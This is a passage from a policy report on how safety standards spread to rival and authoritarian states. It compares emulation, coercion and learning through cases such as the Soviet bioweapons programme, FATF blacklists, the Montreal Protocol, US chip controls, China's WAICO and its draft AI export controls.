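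Governments in Hyde's case wanted aid as well as respect, so emulation was only part of why they adopted the norm. Rewards from stronger states also played a part, as they do under coercion. Such rewards are much less likely to influence China, which does not depend on foreign aid.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union shows the risk of agreements that nobody can check. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and it was one of the three states entrusted with the treaty's official records. Soviet leaders then expanded their biological weapons programme.

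Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that the government set up soon after signing and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that it employed about 30,000 people at its peak. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could make anthrax by the ton.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The secret began to come out a decade later, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. After visiting the city, a team led by the American biologist Matthew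 Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Several things made the deception possible. The treaty had no inspectors, and although a state could complain to the UN Security Council, the Soviet Union had a veto there. The treaty also allowed work on vaccines and other defences, which uses much of the same equipment and many of the same microbes as weapons work. Inside the country, censorship and the secret police kept scientists from speaking out. Some officials also believed that the United States had kept its own programme, although President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969.

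Like the ABM Treaty, the convention was a negotiated agreement, but the case still shows how far decoupling can go when a state gains standing from a promise and sees a military advantage in breaking it. AI safety commitments have some of the same weaknesses. A data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't tell from its size or power use whether the developer is testing a model for dangerous capabilities or improving those capabilities.

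### Can paper promises gain force later?

A government may regret a promise it made for show. In August 1975, the Soviet Union and 34 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet government wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and accepted language on human rights in return. In 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to document Soviet violations of the Act. Activists in Czechoslovakia also cited the Act in Charter 77, a demand for civil rights.

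Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the groups monitoring compliance with the 1975 Helsinki Accords helped end Communist rule. In the short term, however, Soviet authorities sent Yuri Orlov, the Moscow group's founder, to a labour camp, and arrests had forced the group to disband by 1982. Economic decline and Gorbachev's choices also help explain the end of Communist rule, so historians cannot easily say how much the accords contributed.

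In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the political scientist Beth Simmons found that treaties improved conduct most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens of stable democracies needed the treaties less, while citizens of stable autocracies had little chance of using them. Courts have to be able to rule against the government, as Ukraine's Supreme Court did when it annulled the 2004 run-off, though huge crowds were protesting at the time.

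Officials can be more useful than courts in an autocracy, because they already work inside the government. Finnemore and Sikkink describe Peter Haas's research on efforts to clean up the Mediterranean. Ecologists persuaded governments to create environmental agencies and staff them with like-minded experts. Algeria, then a one-party state, at first saw pollution control as a threat to its development but later supported it. A ministry with a duty to test AI models might likewise hire people who think testing matters and who might then push for more of it. This is less likely if security officials see the tests as a threat to a weapons programme, as they would have in the Soviet case.

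### AI laws in Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Two authoritarian states outside the main rivalry have passed AI laws that resemble the EU's. Kazakhstan's president signed one in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed another the following month.

| | EU AI Act | Vietnam | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal | High, medium, low | High, medium, minimal |
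| Forbidden uses | Include social scoring and harmful manipulation | Include deceptive fakes and exploiting vulnerable people | Include social scoring and harmful manipulation |
| Special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | No | No |
| Start | In stages from February 2025 | March 2026 | January 2026 |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan both took from the EU the idea that duties should increase with risk. Vietnam's medium level, which is close to the EU's "limited" category, covers systems that might mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI. Providers classify their own systems and must show that high-risk ones meet set requirements. Kazakhstan's list of forbidden uses follows the EU's closely and includes limits on emotion recognition and on facial recognition in public.

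Neither country adopted the part of the EU law that matters most for catastrophic risk, its duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. This is understandable, because neither has a company that trains such models. They also didn't adopt fines as large as the EU's. Vietnam's law excludes systems used solely for defence and security.

The timing suggests emulation more than learning. Both countries copied the high-risk category before the EU had enforced its own rules for it, so they had no results to study. They might also have wanted to reassure foreign investors, which would be a form of competition. South Korea was another available model, since it had passed a law with some similar features in December 2024.

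It is too early to tell whether the laws are changing what companies do. Vietnam gave systems already in use until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Kazakhstan's law has applied for less than a year. Good early signs would be a published list of systems that officials have classed as high-risk, or a case in which a regulator kept one off the market. Citizens and courts are unlikely to make the ministries in charge enforce the rules in either country, so much depends on whether the ministries want to.

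### China as a source of norms

Authoritarian states can also create their own norms. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. China's Foreign Ministry, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

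The first signatories of the agreement to establish a global AI co-operation body included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Twelve were Asian countries and 10 were African (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). When China ratified the agreement in November, a foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*).

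That is about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. China is also the only country in the group that is a leading developer of AI models. A safety norm needs such countries to take part, just as a landmine ban needs the countries that make landmines.

So far, WAICO's programme has focused more on access to AI than on safety. Graylin and colleagues report that Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres for South-East Asia and Africa. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Members may therefore come to see sharing AI widely as the mark of a responsible state. This norm could conflict with safety practices such as staged release, which depend on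 limiting access.

Observers disagree about whether WAICO competes with the UN, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva ten days before the signing. Some think it does, noting that no major Western democracy has joined. They suspect that China wants to set standards and make developing countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. Others think WAICO complements the UN's work, because its plans for training and computing power closely match a fund proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing.

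Graylin thinks the first group is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do in practice. Chinese academics tend to stress the second point. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the UN the main channel for global AI governance and WAICO a platform for developing countries. It also notes that the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China, has rejected duplication in AI governance. WAICO's first work programme should provide better evidence than either side's predictions. If WAICO wrote its own testing standards without reference to the UN's work, the case that it is competing with the UN would be much stronger.

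China's rules can also spread without WAICO. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe three routes: international standards bodies, agreements with other governments, and technology exports, which they consider the most important. A government that buys Chinese data centres and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules more for convenience than for standing.

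These routes would spread a mixture of safety and political control. Under one Chinese standard, developers are to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that includes political content. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to compete harder in this field, but their evidence shows China's efforts better than its success. For example, they count 505 proposals that China made to two international standards bodies in 2025 but do not show how many foreign governments have adopted its rules.

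### Xi's "human control" language

On 24 September 2026, Xi stood beside President Trump at the White House and said that AI development should always remain "under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), a report for Fortune, noted that speakers at the UN Security Council, including Yoshua Bengio, had used almost the same words the day before. At the Shanghai conference in July, a leading AI safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

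Xi probably did not take the phrase from the Security Council, because the Chinese government had already used it for years. In 2021, a Chinese government committee issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control, and the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023 did the same. Chinese officials may have picked up the idea from foreign scientists, who were discussing it by 2017, or arrived at it themselves. Chinese policy documents have also long called for technology to be "controllable", which can mean that the state controls it or that foreigners cannot cut off access to it.

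The speech is better evidence that Chinese leaders see the phrase as a mark of responsibility. Xi used it before an American audience on a day when Trump was playing down the need for new rules, which made China look like the more careful power. Using the phrase this way fits emulation well, but it is the shallowest kind of adoption. Loss of control was still a low priority for Chinese laboratories in July, though Graylin and colleagues found that some safety institutes were paying more attention to it.

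The phrase did not appear in the joint statement that Xi, Trump and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen two months later. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, has four points and does not mention AI. It affirms that a nuclear war must never be fought, but does not repeat the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The omission is only weak evidence about China's views, since any of the three governments could have kept the subject out.

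Xi's words might still matter inside China, where officials often quote the leader to justify a policy. A regulator who wanted laboratories to test whether their models could escape human control could now cite him.

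## Can pressure make a rival state adopt a safety standard?

A government that adopts a safety rule for the sake of its reputation can stop at the announcement. A stronger state may try to push it further through coercion, which has four main tools:

- A threat promises harm, such as trade sanctions, unless the target changes its policy.
- A blacklist names countries that fall short of a standard. Banks, investors and trading partners then do most of the punishing.
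- Conditional access means supplying a valuable good, such as advanced chips, only to buyers who accept set safety or security rules.
- Payment covers some of the cost of adopting the standard.

All four depend on a demand that the target can meet. If a state withholds a good no matter what its rival does, it may weaken the rival, but it gives the rival no reason to change its policy.

### The sanctions paradox

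In August 1990 the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait. They cost Iraq about half its pre-war national income, yet it gave up no territory until an American-led coalition attacked. A year later the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the next election, and the new government agreed to a freeze. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) asks why the milder pressure worked when the much more severe sanctions failed.

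He argues that a target considers its future disputes with the state applying the pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions would do a country 10 units of harm and giving in would do 6. A country that expects few further disputes gives in, but a rival expects many and fears that a concession will make it look weak or give its opponent an advantage. If the rival counts that as 5 more units of harm, giving in would do 11 in total, so it holds out.

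The same expectation makes governments more eager to impose sanctions on rivals, because they gain when a rival loses. The paradox is that states use sanctions most readily against the countries least likely to yield. Drezner still expects sanctions to win moderate concessions from a rival, and significant ones from an ally, if they hurt the target far more than the sender.

Drezner tested the theory statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) and found strong support for it. His book adds case studies of Russia's pressure on other former Soviet republics and of American efforts to keep both Koreas from building nuclear weapons. In 1976 South Korea, which relied on American protection, gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in 1994 only in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors,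 and it tested a bomb in 2006.

Sanctions may achieve more than the record shows. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Drezner argues that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede as soon as it is threatened. Most successes would then come before any sanctions were imposed, so counts of sanctions would miss them. Rivals may also hide their concessions. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had left outsiders unsure of this partly to deter Iran. But hidden success is hard to find in Iran's case. Drezner concludes in *How not to sanction* that the sanctions the United States reimposed in 2018 caused crippling costs without observable concessions.

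### Blacklists that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a group of rich countries founded in 1989, sets the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot fine a country, but in 2000 it began publishing a list of places that did not cooperate. The first list had 15, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. FATF added eight more in 2001, and by October 2006 all 23 had reformed enough to come off.

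The FATF now keeps two lists. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan for fixing their weaknesses. For countries on the blacklist, the FATF asks its members to apply extra checks and sometimes stronger countermeasures. Under rules it adopted in 2010, it reviewed any country that scored poorly on at least 10 of the 16 most important standards. By late 2024 it had publicly named more than 100 countries and territories under this system, and more than 80 of them had reformed enough to leave the lists.

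The list has little formal force, but the political scientist Julia Morse explains in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that banks make it effective. Banks risk heavy fines for handling dirty money, so they use the list to decide which countries are risky. They lend less to listed countries, and local banks that lose business press their own government for reform. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. Thailand, for example, went on the blacklist in February 2012, passed a terrorist-financing law early the next year and left the list that June.

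*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of national income. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent did not change. Some of the drop in capital inflows may be due to problems that countries had before the FATF listed them.

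The FATF's lists have changed laws more than practice. In a 2022 review, the FATF judged that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed scored low or moderate on how well businesses prevented money laundering.

### Why Russia complied and Iran did not

Russia was on the first FATF list in June 2000. It passed a law against money laundering in August 2001, set up an agency to track suspicious payments, left the list in October 2002 and became a FATF member the following June. It wanted foreign investment and a full place among the leading economies, and its relations with Washington were unusually good after the attacks of September 2001. Membership also gave it a say over future rules, so Russia gained more from complying than its removal from the list.

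The Russian reforms had limits. Between 2010 and 2014, criminals moved at least $20 billion out of Russia using Moldovan courts and banks in Moldova and Latvia. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but has repeatedly rejected Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia.

Iran cooperated more when it expected less conflict. It agreed to a reform plan in June 2016, soon after the nuclear deal with the United States and other powers took effect, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) suspended its countermeasures. The United States left the deal in 2018. Hardliners in Tehran then argued that the reforms would expose how Iran evaded sanctions and supported allies such as Hezbollah, and they delayed approval of two treaties that the FATF wanted Iran to join. The FATF restored full countermeasures in February 2020. Iran approved both treaties in 2025,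 but with reservations, and stayed on the blacklist.

North Korea wrote to the FATF in 2014 promising to carry out a reform plan, but it too remains on the blacklist. It has few links with foreign banks, so being blacklisted adds little to the effect of other sanctions.

Drezner's theory fits this contrast well. Iran feared that its enemies would use what it disclosed. A Chinese laboratory might have the same fear if an American agency demanded its test results. But China has accepted outside scrutiny in finance. It joined the FATF in 2007, a few months after its first law against money laundering took effect, and a team led by the International Monetary Fund inspected its anti-money-laundering system in 2018. Rival states may find it easier to comply with a body in which they have a vote than with each other.

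An AI blacklist would need businesses to enforce it, as banks enforce financial blacklists. Cloud providers, insurers or large corporate customers could refuse to deal with laboratories that skipped safety tests, but they would do so reliably only if they risked a penalty for dealing with one.

### Trade limits and money brought China into the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and foam. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and later had to stop exporting to them. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these bans made joining more attractive as membership grew, because an outsider had fewer countries left to trade with.

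China and India still stayed out at first. Both expected to make many more refrigerators and objected to paying for damage that rich countries had caused. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In June 1990 its members also created a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and would get up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

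In the earlier payoff model, the trade limits made staying out more expensive and the fund made joining cheaper. The import ban and the fund began in the same year, so we cannot tell from the timing which mattered more. Western governments had imposed sanctions on China after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, but these poor relations did not prevent a deal. Giving up an AI capability would look much riskier than giving up CFCs, because CFCs had no military value and China could expect to make refrigerators just as well without them.

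### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

The treaty's fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China reported that production had ended in 2007. Scientists could check such claims without entering China because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, in the atmosphere was falling only half as fast as it had been before 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, where annual emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes in CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and the researchers used computer models of the weather to work out where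 the air had come from.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese makers of insulating foam. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected more than a thousand businesses and closed illegal plants. In 2021 Park and colleagues reported that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level by 2019.

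Station data showed where the emissions came from and how large they were. Chinese officials had at first replied that the small illegal plants they found could not account for the global rise, but the data made that position hard to maintain. Other countries imposed no trade penalties, so exposure and the inspections that followed were probably the main reasons compliance improved. It also helped that private companies were breaking China's own rules. Exposure would have less effect on a government that had ordered the violation itself, as the Soviet government did with biological weapons.

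Even this unusually good monitoring took about five years to reveal the problem, and the stations covered only part of China. A skipped safety test at a laboratory would be harder to detect because it leaves no trace that stations like these could measure.

### What have American chip controls demanded?

Advanced chips are probably the strongest lever the United States has over Chinese AI developers. People in the industry told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders, and that Chinese labs still trained their best models largely on American-designed hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad.

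The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, then tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. President Trump later loosened them. In December 2025, he said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful but not leading chip, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, and the new rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide such companies with significant computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips there would end up in China. The Commerce Department's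 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions.

None of these rules offered a Chinese laboratory more chips in return for testing its models, publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. The closest was a January 2026 rule on the H200, which required a Chinese buyer to show adequate security procedures and the chips to pass independent tests in the United States. But the tests checked the chips' performance, and the security procedures concerned who would use the chips. The controls on China have denied capability, and none of their conditions concerned how dangerous a model might be.

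Chinese developers therefore had no safety demand to accept or refuse. The controls cannot show whether China would trade a safety practice for chips, because the United States has never offered that trade.

### Security conditions in the Gulf

The United States has attached conditions to Gulf companies' access to its AI technology. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

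| Form of pressure | What the target must do | What it gains | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF lists | Pass and apply set laws | Removal from the list | Visiting assessors |
| Montreal Protocol | Phase out listed chemicals | Trade, money and extra time | Governments, through reports, and scientists, through air samples |
| Gulf chip licences | Secure the chips and report on them | Advanced chips | American officials |
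| Chip controls on China | No safety practice | Nothing for safer models | Nobody checks model safety |

The Gulf case shows that two autocracies, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, will accept intrusive terms from a country they treat as a protector. Drezner would predict this, since neither expects to fight the United States. They also had little to lose by moving away from Chinese suppliers, whose chips were worse.

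Even there, the published terms aimed to keep chips and technology out of Chinese hands and did not require dangerous-capability tests. G42 does have a frontier safety framework, but it had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, which explains the framework without any pressure from chip licences. The United States could add model testing to future licences, and this would be much easier to try with Gulf buyers than with China.

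### Should Washington use chips as leverage for safety?

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, thinks pressure has to come before any serious agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing will not accept limits while it believes it can catch up. He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks closing the loopholes in the chip controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would keep to them for fear of being caught and punished.

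McGuire does not want to trade chips for safety, and the two governments left chips out of their 2026 talks. His plan therefore relies on fear of a stronger opponent, which makes it vulnerable to the sanctions paradox. He cites Chinese military strategists who believe that Soviet concessions on arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A government that has drawn this lesson may become more determined to resist as it falls further behind. But Drezner expects a rival to make some concessions when the pressure hurts it much more than it hurts the country applying it, and McGuire's plan is meant to create that imbalance.

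Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a different argument for chip controls, which Anthropic and others make about AI systems that could soon build their own successors. The argument is that if such systems are dangerous enough that developers should slow down, the United States can safely do so only if China slows too. Chip controls would slow China and give the United States time to take precautions. That might make the world safer, but it would not lead China to adopt a safety standard.

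Critics reply that controls make Chinese models less safe. People in Shanghai said that laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing, but gave no figures. A stronger objection is that pressure changes behaviour only if the target believes that complying will end the pressure. Several Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and Huawei has accepted internally that it will stay on the American restricted list permanently, so it has nothing to gain by changing its safety practices.

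Graylin suggests testing the opposite approach on a small scale. Washington would conditionally remove a few less-sensitive Chinese companies from its restricted lists, while the two sides worked on a common vocabulary for AI incidents and a set of safety tests that both recognised. Washington could put the companies back on the lists if China did not keep its side of the agreement. Graylin concedes that the United States currently lacks both the officials to run such an arrangement and the political support to sustain it.

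Cloud computing might be a better way to make access conditional on safety than selling chips. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers. Rhodium does not propose attaching safety conditions to this, but a provider could require test results before a large training run and cut off a customer that failed to supply them. Both would be harder to do with chips already in a Chinese data centre. China would be reluctant to depend so heavily on American providers, and it has already tried to do without American chips so that it can build up its own industry.

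The leverage may also shrink. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that restricting a technology delays only those who have no other way to get it. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from six times what Chinese firms have to twelve times. By 2030 the advantage could be seventeen times if China's own chip production grows slowly, but only five times if it grows fast. A bargain that depends on Chinese demand for American chips would be easier to strike before that production grows.

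### Did the controls encourage open models?

Chinese developers released many more open-weight models after the controls began. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that users had built over 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. Luong argues that this openness helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the leaders despite having less computing power.

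In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in the weeks around four American policy events from 2022 to 2024. After the events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

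The pattern fits the idea that developers turn to models they can run and adapt themselves when foreign supplies look uncertain. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Jin and colleagues inferred each developer's country from the time of day, so the "Chinese" group probably includes Europeans and other Asians. One of the four events was a law that mainly subsidised American chip factories. Another, in December 2024, came less than four weeks before DeepSeek released a much-discussed open model, which would have attracted copying anyway.

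Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish their models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* mentions that DeepSeek won attention from investors and potential recruits by doing so. It adds that a company with few chips struggles to serve users while training its next model, so letting others run the current one is convenient. The controls probably strengthened a trend that had other causes.

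If so, denying chips to Chinese laboratories may have unintentionally set back safety by encouraging the form of release that foreign regulators find hardest to influence. Lawfare makes the related point that American tools restrict what goes into Chinese AI development but cannot affect the incentives inside China. The city of Beijing, for instance, was handing out vouchers for computing power in 2026.

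### China copies the tool

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on AI. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or with certain world-leading capabilities could face restrictions.

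The proposal would still allow a lot of business. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would have simplified licensing. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that follows AI safety in China, concluded that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight models.

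Several pieces of evidence suggest that China borrowed from the United States. *Rethinking Technology Export Controls* (Polk, 2026) describes a paper that researchers at four Chinese government-affiliated institutes published in March. The researchers called the management of the existing catalogue "weak" and proposed new tests for what to restrict, which they explicitly modelled on the American system. A technology would qualify only if China led the world in it, foreigners could not easily get it elsewhere, and restricting it did not cost China too much. The paper was not official policy, but it shows that Chinese experts had studied the American system closely.

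The timing is further evidence of this. In early June the United States briefly restricted Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), Reuters reported a month later that Beijing was considering controls on Chinese models. There was a precedent in October 2025, when China announced controls on rare earths, metals that are important for electronics and weapons, ten days after the United States extended its own restrictions to companies half-owned by blacklisted firms. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* matches the Chinese rules clause by clause with American ones. Both countries claimed authority over goods made abroad with their technology.

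China might have restricted AI exports without the American example. It has had its export-control catalogue since 2001, and *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites analysts who present the change as routine now that China exports technology as well as importing it. Most likely, China had more technology to protect as it came to lead in more fields, and it protected that technology with a design learned from the United States. This was not coercion, because the United States had not pressed China to adopt export controls, even though the American controls were themselves a tool of pressure.

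The rules that China copied restrict where AI technology can go, but they do not require a laboratory to test a model or delay its release at home. The commerce ministry did give safety reasons, including the danger of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, and said the measures would help keep AI under human control. The draft would restrict some models according to their capabilities, so licensing officials would need a way to measure those capabilities. That could eventually create demand for dangerous-capability tests, which the United States never pressed for.

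## Which mechanism has most often reached adversarial or authoritarian states?

China's draft export controls show that a state can copy a rival's policy, but one case cannot show which mechanism most often spreads policies between rivals. That requires comparing many cases and deciding which mechanism mattered most in each. Two Chinese cases show how difficult this can be.

### How flying in China became safe

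For much of the 1990s, Chinese airlines were arguably the most dangerous in the world. The Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* reported that some had expanded so fast that their pilots flew overtime to handle a 30% rise in passengers in one year. In June 1994, an airliner crashed near Xi'an because mechanics had wrongly connected part of its autopilot system, killing all 160 people on board.

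China's air-safety record then improved. Pasztor (2007), in *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record*, cites a Boeing estimate that the accident rate had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor, sorts countries into three groups by airline passengers' risk of death. Barnett (2015) still had China in the middle group for 2000–2007. MIT News' *Study* reports that he put it in the safest group for 2008–2017, when that group had one death for every 33.1 million boardings. China stayed in the safest group for 2018–2022, according to MIT's *Study*, although a crash in March 2022 killed 132 people.

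American help began well before the worst crashes. *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (Kraus 2010) describes a five-week course that Chinese officials took in 1982 at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. China later modelled its own regulator on the FAA. After the Xi'an crash, Boeing and the FAA helped China rewrite its aviation rules, and Boeing also offered free safety courses and simulator time.

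Two Chinese airliners crashed a few weeks apart in 2002, killing 241 people, and the government put Yang Yuanyuan, a veteran pilot, in charge of the aviation regulator. He sent managers to train with American airlines and manufacturers. When a jet crashed in 2004, he let foreign investigators visit the site within hours. He also allowed the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, to audit Chinese carriers and publish its findings.

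This looks like learning, but China had other reasons to change. Fuller points out in *China's Air Safety Overhaul* that the FAA could have stopped unsafe Chinese airlines from landing in the United States, a threat that would count as coercion. IATA (2007) made its safety audit a condition of membership, and all nine of its mainland Chinese members were on the audit's register. Competition also played a part. A manufacturer in Harbin modified its Y-12 aircraft to meet American requirements, and the FAA certified the plane for sale in the United States in 1995.

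The threat of losing American routes helps explain why China accepted foreign help, but much less of what China did at home. Yang temporarily banned domestic flights after midnight, and the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) describes how he limited the growth of an industry whose fleet had doubled in ten years. At crucial moments, the regulator threatened to stop Chinese airlines from receiving new aircraft until they took safety seriously. There is no sign that a foreign government demanded any of this. Learning therefore seems the best label, with American pressure as a supporting motive.

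Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. The worldwide death rate per boarding fell by about two-thirds between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017. Barnett does not try to explain why, but he notes that the gains were especially sharp in China and Eastern Europe.

Cooperation on air safety also survived political crises. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Contacts between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories broke down in this period, but the aviation regulators agreed on joint research in 2000 and started a programme with ten American companies in 2004. Working together on air safety revealed fewer military secrets than nuclear cooperation did, and American companies profited from it. Boeing made almost $14 billion in China in 2018, according to the USC U.S.-China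 Institute. An American AI developer has no similar stake in the safety of a Chinese model that competes with its own.

### Why China exceeded the bank capital rules

In 1988 a committee of rich countries that meets in Basel, Switzerland, agreed on capital rules for banks, known as the first Basel Accord. None of China's major banks met even this standard in 2002, according to the Japan Times' *Chinese finance comes of age* (2011). In 2012 China issued rules stricter than Basel III, the version the committee wrote after the global financial crisis.

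Basel III requires banks to hold high-quality capital worth 7% of their assets, weighted by risk. China set its minimum at 7.5%, or 8.5% for its most important banks, and planned to finish the change two years early. In 2013 the Basel Committee rated China's rules "compliant" and listed 17 points on which they went further than required.

For *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance*, Knaack (2017) interviewed 12 regulators in China, Hong Kong, the United States and the EU to find out why China adopted strict bank capital rules. One reason was that strict rules cost Chinese banks little. The state had rescued the big banks twice and fixed interest rates in a way that guaranteed them large profits. By September 2012 they already met all of Basel III's capital requirements. Some officials also wanted strict rules to restrain lending, which had grown by a third in 2009.

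But Knaack gives most weight to reputation. For years American regulators had refused to let Chinese banks open branches because they thought Chinese supervision was poor. In 2011 the Federal Reserve blocked ICBC, China's largest bank, from buying the American branches of a Hong Kong bank. It allowed the purchase in the summer of 2012, around the time China issued its stricter rules.

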